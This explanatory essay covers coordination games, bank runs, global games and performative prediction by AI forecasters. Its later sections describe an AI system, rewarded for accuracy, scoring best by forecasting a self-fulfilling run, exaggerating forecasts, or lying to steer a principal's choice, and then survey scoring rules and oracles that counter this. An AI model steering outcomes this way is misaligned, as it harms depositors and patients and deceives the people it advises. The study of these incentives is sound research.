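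In a group of eight, small doubts about each of the others can change what a player chooses. With the payoffs above, a player choosing between 7 and 1 needs at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose 7. If she thinks that each of the seven others will do so with probability 90%, independently, the chance that they all will is 48%, so she chooses 1. At 95% each, the chance is 70%, so she chooses 7. Reading the sheets aloud may have worked by removing a little doubt about each of the other players.

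Related experiments had mixed results. Devetag and colleagues describe one by Bangun, Chaudhuri and others (2006) in which written advice was enough in a simpler game with a similar conflict between safety and the best outcome. In another, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2010) recommended that groups of five choose the best outcome. When the groups' members changed every round, the recommendation failed whether it was given on paper or read aloud, and only a larger, publicly announced bonus worked. Groups that stayed together generally coordinated without any help.

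### When exchanged messages did better

In an experiment by Devetag and colleagues, coordination did not improve with each layer of shared knowledge, although they had expected it to. Ninety students in Rome played 13 rounds in pairs, with a random partner each round. The first three rounds were the same for everybody. From the fourth round, most players received a suggestion to choose 7, with a note that both partners would earn the maximum if they both did.

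One group saw the suggestion on their own screens in every round, with no indication that anyone else had received it. A second group saw it and also had to click a button to send it to their partner. They then received the same message from their partner and a notice that the partner had read theirs. A third group heard the experimenter read the suggestion aloud once, before the fourth round. The table also includes a group that received no advice.

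| How players received the advice | Players | Average choice they predicted for round 4 | Pairs in which both chose 7, rounds 4–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | 4.57 | 13.8% |
| On their own screen | 30 | 5.47 | 27.3% |
| On screen and exchanged with the partner | 26 | 6.18 | 52% |
| Read aloud | 18 | 5.88 | 28.8% |

Reading the advice aloud did no better than showing it privately, and exchanging messages did far better than either. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, by contrast, a loudspeaker worked better than a messenger who informed both partners. The success of messages is also hard to reconcile with the electronic mail game, since the players who coordinated best had exchanged only a couple of confirmations.

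The difference may be partly due to repetition, since the players who heard the advice aloud heard it only once, while the others saw it ten times. But repetition cannot explain all of it. In the fourth round, immediately after the announcement, 60% of those who had heard it chose 7, compared with 80% of those who had exchanged messages.

Devetag and colleagues think the exchange worked as a kind of commitment. A player who receives the advice from her partner may trust him to follow it, and because she also sent it to him, she may feel that he expects the same of her. The players had to send the message, so it was weak evidence of their intentions. But it came from the one person whose choice mattered to the recipient in that round, whereas an announcement to the whole room gave her no specific information about that person.

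Players in the private condition, who saw the suggestion only on their own screens, may also have assumed that everyone had received it, contrary to the experimenters' intention. They predicted higher choices from the others than players with no advice did, which Devetag and colleagues take as a strong sign that they made this assumption. If so, players in both advice conditions believed the advice was widely shared, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people believe it is not.

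Group size also matters. With these payoffs, a player in a pair needs to be only 50% sure of the other person, while a player in a group of eight needs to be about 91% sure of each of the other seven. Advice that has probably reached the others may therefore be enough for a pair but not for a larger group. A bank's 100 depositors are more like the group of eight, although a bank can survive some withdrawals, whereas one low choice is enough to make coordination fail in a minimum-effort group.

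Finally, the samples were small. Only 18 people, in two sessions, heard the advice read aloud. The statistical tests also appear to count the same people's choices over ten rounds as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The result is a good reason to doubt that a public announcement always works better than a personal message, but it is not strong evidence that publicity is useless in large groups.

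The experiments are also better evidence about reassurances than about warnings. In *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) describe coordination as a form of cooperation in which people benefit themselves and others at once. That fits players who all try to choose 7, but not depositors who run on a bank. If the payoff calculations above are a guide, a warning to those depositors could succeed with less publicity than the groups of eight needed.

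### A soap opera in private and in public

In his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*, Michael Chwe argued that public communication influences people partly by creating common knowledge. A 2013 field experiment tested this idea in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. A researcher working with UNESCO used a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The aim was to change attitudes to violence against women, which depend partly on what people think their neighbours will tolerate.

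The town had a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall, but hills kept the sound from reaching some areas clearly. In the areas out of range, randomly chosen households received the soap opera on a CD and listened to it at home, with no reason to think that others had it too. Within range, the loudspeaker broadcast the soap opera to everyone, and randomly chosen households were also invited to listen to it together in a cafeteria. The researcher then surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

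The table compares people invited to the public meeting with those who received the CD, after adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall. The first three rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| Outcome | Difference between meeting and CD |
|---|---|
| Belief that the community sees the violence as a serious problem | +0.65 |
| Belief that such violence is a recurring problem in the town | about +0.35 |
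| Optimism that the violence will decline | −0.42 |
| Would teach children to share housework equally | +16 percentage points |
| Would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | +20 percentage points |
| Signed a petition for a support group | +20 percentage points |

The CD had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing. People within range of the loudspeaker who had not been invited to listen together also changed their views of the problem and of what the community thought about it. The evidence that they changed their own attitudes and actions was weaker. Publicity alone therefore seems to have had some effect, and the invitation may have added to it.

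The fall in optimism suggests that publicity can spread unintended messages too. The broadcast may have made it common knowledge that neighbours rejected the violence, but also that the violence was widespread. Listeners may also have expected some men to react badly to more open opposition.

The experiment's main weakness is that hills, rather than random assignment, determined who could hear the loudspeaker. Households in the two areas were similar on the characteristics the researcher checked, but could have differed in other ways. Only about one in four invited households went to the meeting, though others listened from home or from just outside. Those who heard the broadcast could discuss it afterwards, so the effect may have come partly from conversation. Apart from the petition, the survey measured what people said they would do.

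The script said both that beating women was wrong and that the citizens of Quialana believed it was wrong. People who listened to the CD heard a claim about their neighbours' views, but had no reason to think that those neighbours were hearing it too. A private AI answer telling Anna that other depositors are about to leave would put her in a similar position. She might believe it and act on it, but she would have only the AI system's word for what the others were going to do.

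## Public and private information in models of runs

So far, Anna has known exactly how many withdrawals would make her bank fail, and has had to guess only what the other depositors will do. Real depositors also have to guess how strong the bank is, and their guesses differ. In many models, small differences between these guesses leave only one equilibrium, which makes runs easier to predict. If the depositors also share an accurate public estimate, there can again be several equilibria.

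In a *global game*, each player of a coordination game observes the underlying conditions with some private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used one in 1998 to explain currency attacks.

### How private errors leave one equilibrium

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) starts from Carlsson and van Damme's example of two players deciding whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. When both players know θ, they should both invest if it is above 1 and both stay out if it is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to invest, and also for both to stay out.

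Now suppose each player sees θ with her own small error, typically about 0.1. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out whatever she expects the other to do. A player whose estimate is 0.1 puts a 24% chance on the other's estimate being below 0, in which case he will stay out. Investing is therefore worth at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14 to her, so she stays out too.

The same calculation rules out investing at any estimate below about 0.15. Knowing this, each player expects the other to stay out below 0.15, which rules out investing below 0.25, then below 0.31, and so on. Similar reasoning from the top shows that a player must invest if her estimate is above 1, then above 0.85, 0.75, 0.69, and so on. The two sequences converge to 0.5, so each player invests if her estimate is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below.

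This result holds however small the errors are, as long as they are not zero. Morris and Yildiz, in *Crises*, describe it as a classic benchmark in which only one action remains reasonable for each player, whatever she observes, as the errors shrink towards zero. With two players, it is the action that does best against someone equally likely to choose either action.

Small errors have such a large effect because they destroy common knowledge, much as lost messengers did for the two generals. Suppose that depositors' estimates of how many withdrawals would sink the bank can be wrong by up to 2. If Anna's estimate is 70, the true figure may be 68 and another depositor's estimate 66. That depositor may in turn think that a third estimates 62. After 18 such steps, the chain reaches an imagined depositor who thinks the bank is already failing and withdraws whatever the others do. A similar chain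 of higher estimates ends with a depositor who thinks the bank would survive even if everybody withdrew.

### A cutoff for the 100 depositors

The same reasoning gives a single cutoff for the 100-depositor bank. The bank's *breaking point* is the number of withdrawals that would make it fail. Each depositor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the breaking point, and withdraws if that estimate is below the cutoff and stays if it is above.

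A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between staying and leaving. The others will leave if their estimates are lower than hers. She doesn't know how her estimate ranks among the 100, so the number of others who leave is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. If the breaking point is 70, the chance that at least 70 leave is 30%. Staying is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, so she stays. If the breaking point is 50, the chance of failure is 50% and staying is worth −2.5, so she leaves. She is indifferent when the chance of failure is 40%, so the cutoff is 60.

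When errors are small, a bank with a breaking point of 70 is therefore safe, and one with a breaking point of 50 suffers a run. The run is still a waste, because the weaker bank would also have survived if everyone had stayed.

Morris and Shin point out that a depositor can reach this result without working through layers of belief, by treating every share of leavers as equally likely and choosing accordingly. They call such beliefs *Laplacian*, after the mathematician Laplace, who proposed treating unknown events this way. The belief is usually wrong. If Anna's estimate is 90, she can be almost certain that the others' estimates are also above 60 and that they will stay, but the Laplacian belief still leads her to the right choice.

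A single cutoff also lets us predict how a change in the payoffs affects runs. If depositors at a failed bank lost 5 instead of 15, they would tolerate a 67% chance of failure, and the cutoff would fall from 60 to about 33. In Morris and Shin's similar currency model, speculators choose whether to sell a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed, and the central bank abandons the fixed rate if enough of them sell. A credit line from foreign banks makes an attack less likely because it makes speculators less confident that the others will attack. It has this effect even though, when errors are tiny, the central bank never needs the credit to defeat an attack.

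### What a shared estimate changes

So far, the depositors have had only private evidence. Suppose they also read a broadcast answer in which an AI system estimates the breaking point. This estimate is a *public signal* because everyone sees the same figure, though it may be wrong. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning set out the standard model for this situation, in which people decide whether to attack a currency, a bank or some other status quo.

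The model has so many depositors that no single one affects whether the bank fails. The breaking point θ is now the share of depositors who must leave for the bank to fail, so 0.7 means 70%. Before receiving any evidence, depositors consider all values of θ equally likely. Each then gets a private estimate of θ, and they all see the public estimate *z*. The errors in these estimates are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for the private estimates and τ for the public one.

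For any given *z*, an equilibrium consists of two cutoffs. Depositors leave if their private estimate is below *x\**, and the bank fails if θ is below θ\*. Two conditions connect these cutoffs:

- At a breaking point of θ\*, the share of depositors who leave is just enough to make the bank fail. If Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, this means Φ((*x\** − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*.
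- A depositor whose private estimate is exactly *x\** sees a 40% chance of failure and is indifferent. Her best guess of θ is a weighted average of *x\** and *z*, with weights 1/σ² and 1/τ².

Substituting *x\** from the first condition into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(θ\*) − (σ/τ²) θ\* = √(1 + σ²/τ²) Φ⁻¹(0.6) − (σ/τ²) *z*.

If the public estimate is so poor that τ is very large, this reduces to θ\* = 0.6, the cutoff found earlier for purely private evidence.

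Once the AI system has published its estimate, the right-hand side is a fixed number. The number of equilibria is therefore the number of values of θ\* at which the left-hand side equals it. The term Φ⁻¹(θ\*) always rises with θ\*. Its slope is smallest at θ\* = 0.5, where it is √(2π), or about 2.51. The other term pulls the left-hand side down with a constant slope of σ/τ². If the downward pull never exceeds the upward slope, the left-hand side always rises and there is exactly one equilibrium. The condition is

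σ/τ² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

If σ/τ² is larger, the left-hand side rises, falls and rises again, so it can take the same value three times.

Suppose the private error σ is 0.1. With a public error τ of 0.3, the ratio is 0.1/0.09 = 1.11 and there is one equilibrium. With a public error of 0.15, the ratio is 0.1/0.0225 = 4.44 and there are several equilibria for some public estimates. The table shows θ\* as a number of depositors out of 100, and the bank fails if its true breaking point is below this number.

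| Error in the public estimate | Estimate is 50 | Estimate is 60 | Estimate is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68 | 61 | 53 |
| 0.15 | 4, 34 or 99 | 1, 57 or 98 | below 1 |

With the less accurate estimate, good news makes runs less likely and bad news makes them more likely, but each published figure gives only one cutoff. With the more accurate one, a published figure of 60 could leave almost every bank safe or bring down almost every bank, depending on what depositors expect of one another. The middle value is unstable, like the 69% tipping point in the original example. Several equilibria exist only if the published figure is between about 45 and 69. At 70, the news is good enough to rule out a run on all but the very weakest banks.

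In the second row, each depositor's private evidence is still more accurate than the public estimate, but this does not ensure a single equilibrium. Anna learns from the public estimate both about the bank and about what the other depositors have read, so it is a better guide to their behaviour than her private estimate. With a private error of 0.1, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if the public error is at least 0.2.

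Making all the information more accurate doesn't necessarily help either. If private and public errors both halve, the ratio doubles, because the public error is squared in the denominator. Halving both errors twice raises the ratio from 1.11 to 4.44.

In a slightly different model, Morris and Shin also find that a public signal can still affect what people do even when their private evidence is so good that they hardly use the signal to judge the underlying conditions. They suggest that this helps explain why financial markets seem to overreact to announcements.

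### Better answers and less independent evidence

A more accurate broadcast answer from an AI system can make a run possible where it was not before. Reducing the public error from 0.3 to 0.15 gives depositors a better idea of the bank's strength, but a middling answer then no longer determines what they will do. This doesn't mean a run becomes likely. The model shows which outcomes are possible but not which one depositors will expect, and the status quo favours a calm bank.

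The accuracy of a public signal may also depend on what people know privately. Angeletos and Werning add a financial market to the model, in which people trade on their private information and everyone sees the resulting price. When their private information improves, the price becomes more informative, which makes it easier for people to predict one another's actions. In the basic version of this model, several equilibria exist whenever the private errors are small enough, which is the opposite of the result without a market. Angeletos and Werning find a similar result when people can see a noisy measure of what others are doing. An AI system that summarised what thousands of depositors were saying about their bank might have the same effect as the market price, since its answer would become more accurate as the depositors became better informed.

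Several equilibria can also return if readers stop gathering their own evidence, even if the AI system's answers don't change. With a public error of 0.3, there is a single equilibrium as long as the private error is no more than about 0.23. Depositors who used to read the bank's accounts and had a private error of 0.1 might now only skim the headlines. If their error rose to 0.3, the ratio would be 3.33, well above the limit.

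Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model the incentive readers might have to do this, though not in the context of runs. In their model, people need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to make good decisions. A person's effort to learn teaches her about her own situation and adds a little to her community's general knowledge. AI advice tailored to her situation replaces part of this effort. She makes better decisions in the short term, but doesn't consider that her learning also helped others. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge can eventually disappear, which the paper calls "knowledge collapse".

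The comparison with depositors is imperfect. In this model, only personal advice discourages effort, while general knowledge encourages it by making it more productive. A public estimate of a bank's strength is closer to general knowledge, so it might lead some readers to investigate further, whereas a personal answer to "Should I move my savings?" is more likely to replace their own research. If AI systems depend on what people have learned, their answers should also eventually become less accurate as people learn less, and a larger public error makes a single equilibrium more likely. The danger may therefore be greatest when readers have stopped checking but the shared answers are still good.

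### When users of the same chatbot share its errors

Depositors who consult different chatbots don't all read the same answer, but those who use the same one may be misled in the same way. Sverchkov and Wang (2025), in *Deposit Clustering*, model a similar pattern among a bank's depositors, who are divided into communities of equal size, such as clients of the same venture capitalists. Each depositor's estimate of the bank's strength contains an error that she shares with her whole community, plus a tiny error of her own.

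This game has a single equilibrium, in which depositors run if their estimate is below a cutoff. The cutoff rises as the number of communities falls, so depositors in a few large communities run on stronger banks than depositors in many small ones. Clustering changes how a depositor at the cutoff thinks the share of leavers is related to the bank's strength. She still considers every share of leavers equally likely and has the same beliefs about the bank, and everyone's estimates are as accurate as before.

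In a simplified example, the return from staying is the bank's earnings multiplied by the share of depositors who stay. A depositor thinks the bank is equally likely to earn 20 or 10, and that the share who stay is equally likely to be 75% or 25%. If everyone has independent evidence, the others will tend to stay when the bank is strong. In the extreme case, 75% stay when it earns 20 and 25% stay when it earns 10, so she gets either 20 × 0.75 = 15 or 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, an average of 8.75. If everyone shares the same error, the others will follow the shared estimate whether or not it is right, so the share who stay gives her no further information about the bank. Her average return is then 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. If leaving pays 8, she stays when the evidence is independent and leaves when the error is shared.

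The result depends on each withdrawal doing more damage when the bank is stronger. That isn't true of the 100-depositor bank, where a depositor who stays gets either 10 or −15 however strong the bank is, so clustering would barely change the cutoff. At a bank where clustering did matter, depositors would run more often if a few large chatbots shared the market than if many small ones did, even if all the chatbots were equally accurate.

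Sverchkov and Wang also find that depositors prefer their community's signal even when they could choose an independent one of similar quality, because the community's signal lets them predict almost exactly what its other users will do. For the same reason, a depositor might choose a chatbot because it is the most popular one. Each depositor's choice would make sense, but together these choices would make costly runs more common.

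Without the tiny individual errors, everybody in a community would have exactly the same evidence, and this model could again have several equilibria. One can think of the errors as small differences in how people understand the same message. A single-number answer leaves little room for such differences, so it may be closer to a fully public signal.

### AI systems that decide for themselves

In the models so far, people read answers and then act. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a financial market in which some traders are AI systems. Each trader either stays or runs, and a crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the system's strength. Running pays 0. Staying always costs *c* and earns *b* only if there is no crisis. With private signals alone, a crisis occurs when the system's strength is below *c*/*b*. The 100-depositor bank's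 payoffs correspond to *c* = 15 and *b* = 25, so the cutoff is again 0.6.

If AI gives traders more precise private signals, the cutoff stays the same but behaviour around it becomes more uniform. Fewer traders run when the system is sound, and almost all of them run when it is not. If AI systems rely on the same data and similar models, more of the information they provide is effectively public, which can bring back multiple equilibria.

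AI systems may also be faster than people. Suppose that a human who tries to run succeeds with probability *p*, while an AI system always succeeds. If a share *μ* of the traders are AI systems, the cutoff becomes

(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*].

With *c*/*b* at 0.6 and *p* at 80%, the cutoff is 0.48 in a market of humans, 0.54 if half the traders are AIs and 0.6 if all are. Faster exits therefore make stronger systems vulnerable, even if nobody's information or preferences change.

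Better private signals and more shared information push σ/τ² in opposite directions, so the model gives no general prediction about whether AI makes multiple equilibria more likely. Danielsson and Uthemann expect shared information to matter, citing common training data, similar designs and few data suppliers, but they do not measure how much of the systems' information is shared.

### A laboratory test of public and private information

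In an experiment reported in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) found that people behaved only slightly differently with public information than with private information, a much smaller difference than the theory might suggest. A longer working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), gives the details of the experiment.

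The researchers ran 25 sessions with 15 students each in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In every round, students made ten choices between a safe option and a risky one that represented an attack on a currency. The safe option paid either 20 or 50 points. The risky option paid *Y* points if enough others also chose it and nothing otherwise. *Y* was a random number between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer attackers an attack needed to succeed.

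In 13 sessions, everyone saw *Y* itself. In the other 12, each student saw a private number that could differ from *Y* by up to 10. The theory predicts a single cutoff when the numbers are private, but allows any cutoff within a wide range when *Y* is public. For sessions with first-time participants, the table compares these predictions with the average value of *Y* above which attacks succeeded.

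| Safe payoff | Attackers needed when *Y* is 50 | Possible cutoffs, public | Observed, public | Predicted, private | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 of 15 | 20–73 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 8 of 15 | 20–76 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 50–73 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 50–76 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 54.7 |

Public information lowered the cutoff by an average of 2.45 points, after adjusting for other differences between the sessions. This made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann's lecture slides on the published study, reports a slightly larger gap of 3.6 points between the students' average individual cutoffs.

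Public information also did not make attacks less predictable. Cutoffs varied about as much across groups with public information as across groups with private information, even though groups with public information could have settled on very different ones. Within a group, a single value of *Y* cleanly separated failed attacks from successful ones in 24 of 26 cases with public information, compared with 9 of 24 with private information. Some of this difference was inevitable, because the private numbers contained random errors.

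Heinemann and colleagues conclude that multiple equilibria are not a good reason to consider public information destabilising. The students with public information behaved roughly as if they thought each of the others was about two-thirds likely to attack, although the researchers arrived at this figure only after seeing the data. If people in similar groups start with similar guesses about one another, they may reach similar outcomes even when the theory allows many.

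This is reassuring, but the public information in the experiment was only a number. It did not recommend an action or predict what the others would do, as a broadcast answer might. It was also perfectly accurate, and no group had both public and private evidence, so the experiment did not test the limit of 2.51.

The experiment may even suggest that public information would make bank runs slightly less common. Attacking was risky but paid everyone more if enough people did it, and public information led students to attack slightly more often. For a depositor, the equivalent choice is to leave their money in the bank. Heinemann and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about lenders to a struggling firm, who can lose money if they all withdraw at once. They expect public information to help these lenders coordinate on keeping the firm in business.

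Computer programs can respond to public information differently from students. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had simple learning programs play a similar attack game, simulating 1,000 sessions for each version. The programs started with no knowledge of the game, tried both actions and gradually favoured the one that had earned more. With public information, they learned to attack less readily, especially when conditions were very uncertain, but their cutoffs varied more from one session to another. Attacks therefore became rarer and harder to predict, the reverse of what happened with the students. These programs learned only from their own profits, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about bank runs, so they may behave differently from both the programs and the students.

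## Forecasts that come true whichever way they point

In the last section's models, an AI system estimated how many withdrawals would make a bank fail. Depositors' reactions to the estimate don't change that number. If the system instead announces the chance that the bank will fail, whether the forecast is right depends on what depositors do after reading it, and more than one forecast may be right.

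Suppose the 100-depositor bank has a 10% chance of failing because of bad loans even if everyone stays, and a 99% chance of failing if everyone leaves. An AI system announces a chance of failure, and all the depositors trust it. As before, they stay if the announced chance is below 40% and leave if it is above. An announcement of 25% would be wrong, because everyone would stay and the true chance would be 10%. An announcement of 60% would also be wrong, because everyone would leave and the true chance would be 99%. But an announcement of either 10% or 99% would be right. Each is a *self-consistent forecast* (in mathematics, a fixed point), meaning it equals the true probability of the event once people have reacted to it.

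If only three depositors read the forecast, the true chance is 10% whatever the system announces, and 10% is the only right answer.

The table compares the two cases using the squared error, a common measure of accuracy. A forecaster who announces probability *p* has an error of (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. If the true probability is *q*, the average error is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

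The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how far the forecast is from the truth.

| Announced chance of failure | True chance, everyone reads it | Average error, everyone reads it | Average error, three people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.88 |

With three readers, the forecaster can reduce only the second term, by telling the truth. With 100, it can also reduce the first by making the bank's fate more predictable. At a self-consistent forecast the second term is zero, leaving *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 if the bank is calm and 0.0099 if there is a run. An AI system that developers reward for accuracy therefore scores best by forecasting the run.

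The AI's track record would not reveal the problem. If it announced a 10% chance of failure for each of 100 such banks, about 10 would fail, and if it announced 99% instead, about 99 would fail. Its forecasts would be accurate in both cases, but about 89 more banks would fail in the second.

### What a reward for accuracy favours

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts under which forecasters normally do best on average by announcing what they believe. But most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

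Switching to another standard rule doesn't help in the bank example. The logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the error measure developers use to train large language models, gives an average penalty of 0.33 for the calm outcome and 0.06 for the run.

These rules favour the more predictable outcome, which isn't always a run. If the bank had only a 0.5% chance of failing when everyone stayed, the expected squared error would be about 0.005, and the forecaster would score better by keeping depositors calm. The danger is greatest for somewhat shaky banks, because their survival is uncertain if depositors stay and a run would remove that uncertainty.

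Adding a bonus of 1 to the forecaster's score whenever the bank survives would change the preference. The rule would still be proper, because a forecaster with no influence over the bank could do nothing to earn the bonus. In the broadcast case, announcing 10% would now score 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 on average, and announcing 99% would score almost nothing. But somebody has to decide which outcome deserves the bonus, which is easy for a bank run and much harder for share prices or an election. Rubi and Johannes object that an oracle that picks the better outcome for humanity needs the right values, and avoiding that requirement was one of the reasons for building an oracle.

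### From election forecasts to machine learning

Economists worried about public forecasts long before AI systems made them. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so turn out wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that forecasters could in principle allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

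*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the proof with a drawing. The announced probability runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting true probability runs up the side. Self-consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal, so if people's reactions vary with the forecast without jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. The proof does not show that there is only one, or that it is a good one.

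*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think that reactions are rarely smooth in social life. The depositors' reactions are not smooth, since they all change their minds at 40%, but their bank happens to have two self-consistent forecasts anyway. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

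Hudson gives an example with no self-consistent forecast. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast up to 70% is too low, and any higher forecast is too high. The squared error is smallest at 70%, but that forecast is still too low, and it leaves these patients without the care that would save most of them.

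Randomising can restore accuracy on average. If the unit's AI system gave a forecast of 70% for five in seven of these patients, chosen at random, and very slightly more for the other two, about 70% of them all would die, which matches the average forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can always find forecasts that are accurate in this sense, however abruptly people react to them. The algorithm publishes forecasts, observes what happens and adjusts. This takes many repetitions, which may be possible in a hospital but not for a country's banks.

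Perdomo also warns that such forecasts can be nearly useless. In one of his examples, the forecasts stay close to 50% and have the largest possible squared error, although announcing either 0% or 100% would have made the event 99% predictable. In the hospital example, 70% of patients die, even though extra care for all of them would have reduced this to 20%.

The modern name for the subject is *performative prediction*. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced it into machine learning in 2020 by studying predictive models whose use changes the data they are judged on. They distinguished two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that results from its own use. For the bank, 10% and 99% are both stable, but only 99%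 is optimal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to improve a model's score: *learning*, or fitting the world as it is, and *steering*, or changing the world to fit the model. Suppose the system has been announcing 10% and depositors are calm. If it announced 99% and nobody reacted, its error would rise from 0.09 to 0.88. But depositors do react, which reduces the error to 0.0099, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

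A system that only learns can still end up at either forecast. Developers often retrain models on recent data. A bank forecaster retrained this way would settle at 10% if it started below 40%, because its new data would come from calm banks, and at 99% if it started above 40%, because the data would come from runs. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data change only slightly when the model does and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Their result doesn't apply to a crowd with a tipping point, which reacts too sharply to changes in the forecast.

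Most of this research concerns predictions about individuals, such as a patient's risk or the videos a user will like. Each prediction affects one person, and the effects add up. A broadcast forecast about a bank is closer to the problem studied in 1954, because everyone reacts to the same number. Depositors also react to one another. The theory allows for this but does not explain it, because it takes the link between forecasts and outcomes as given.

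### When the best-scoring forecast is false

An accuracy reward can also favour forecasts that are not self-consistent, meaning they are not true once people have reacted to them. In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast is still true after depositors react, because a small change to it would not affect what they do. Usually, though, any change in the forecast changes people's behaviour at least a little, and a forecaster can then score higher by exaggerating.

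Suppose each percentage point added to a forecast raises the true chance of an event by a quarter of a point, and 20% is the only self-consistent forecast. The average squared error at 20% is 0.16. If the forecaster announces 5% instead, the true chance falls to about 16% and the average squared error falls to 0.149. The forecast is now 11 points too low, but it scores better because the event has become more predictable. A small move away from the accurate forecast adds little error because the penalty grows with the square of the gap, while the gain from added predictability grows in proportion to the move.

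Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied this problem with oracle AI in mind. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw. If the system announces *p*, the true chance of a run is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

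The self-consistent forecasts of a run are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts each have a squared error of 0.09, while the 60% forecast has a much larger error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% would have a smaller error than all three, at 0.054, even though the true chance of a run would then be 94.6%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. If the link between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations, which used a simple link and either two or five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

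For a yes-or-no question, they found rules that make the error as small as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how sharply people react. The serious practical drawback is that these rules must penalise small errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reports a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation within a particular model of how yes-or-no forecasts affect events.

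Another approach is to train the system to match its forecast to the outcome without treating its influence on that outcome as a way to improve its score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts. The training then doesn't favour the run, but the system may still announce one, depending on where its training started.

A *counterfactual oracle* predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. At a calm bank it would announce 10%, and depositors would prove it right. Rubi and Johannes point out that this may fail when there are several oracles. Suppose two companies each run one, and each oracle's forecast excludes its own effect but includes the effect of people reading the other's. If one announces 99% and its readers would leave in response, the other must also announce 99% to be accurate. Both forecasts are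 then correct, because the run would happen even if either one were withheld.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's joint scoring rule tries to remove the incentive to steer by having AI systems compete. It applies where one person, the "principal", has to choose an action. The principal asks what would happen under each possible action, rather than what will happen, so the forecast doesn't have to account for the principal's response.

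A single forecaster could still manipulate the choice. In an example that Hudson takes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a good result has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. An honest forecast would lead the principal to choose the first action. By falsely giving that action only a 20% chance, the forecaster can get the principal to choose the second, and expects a better score because its result is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, because the principal never tries the first action.

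Under the joint rule, at least two forecasters answer the same questions, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If one steers the principal towards a more predictable action, all the scores rise together, so none gains an advantage. A forecaster can get ahead only by being more accurate than the others about the action that the principal takes.

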